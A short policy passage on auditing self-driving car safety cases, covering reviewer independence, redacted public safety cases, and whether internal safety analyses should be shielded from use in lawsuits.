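For self-driving cars, the Alliance wants companies to be able to use their own staff as reviewers, as long as those reviewers are organisationally separate. Internal reviewers know the software and can find faults early, but they shouldn't have the final say. A regulator could choose the outside auditor and collect the fee from the company, so that an auditor who failed a car wouldn't lose the next contract.

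Secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to catch a bad audit. Companies have a fair reason not to publish a whole safety case, since it contains design choices and test results that competitors would like to see. The Alliance suggests redacted public versions, which would be of some use if they left out the design details but kept the main claims, the thresholds and the unresolved doubts.

In an American lawsuit, a written record of these doubts, such as engineers' worries about school buses, could be very damaging, and the Alliance wants protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. The rule that keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages is a precedent. Some protection would make it easier for engineers to write down what worries them, which the whole method depends on. But if it also covered companies that knew of a danger and did nothing,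 it would remove one of the main reasons to act on those worries.
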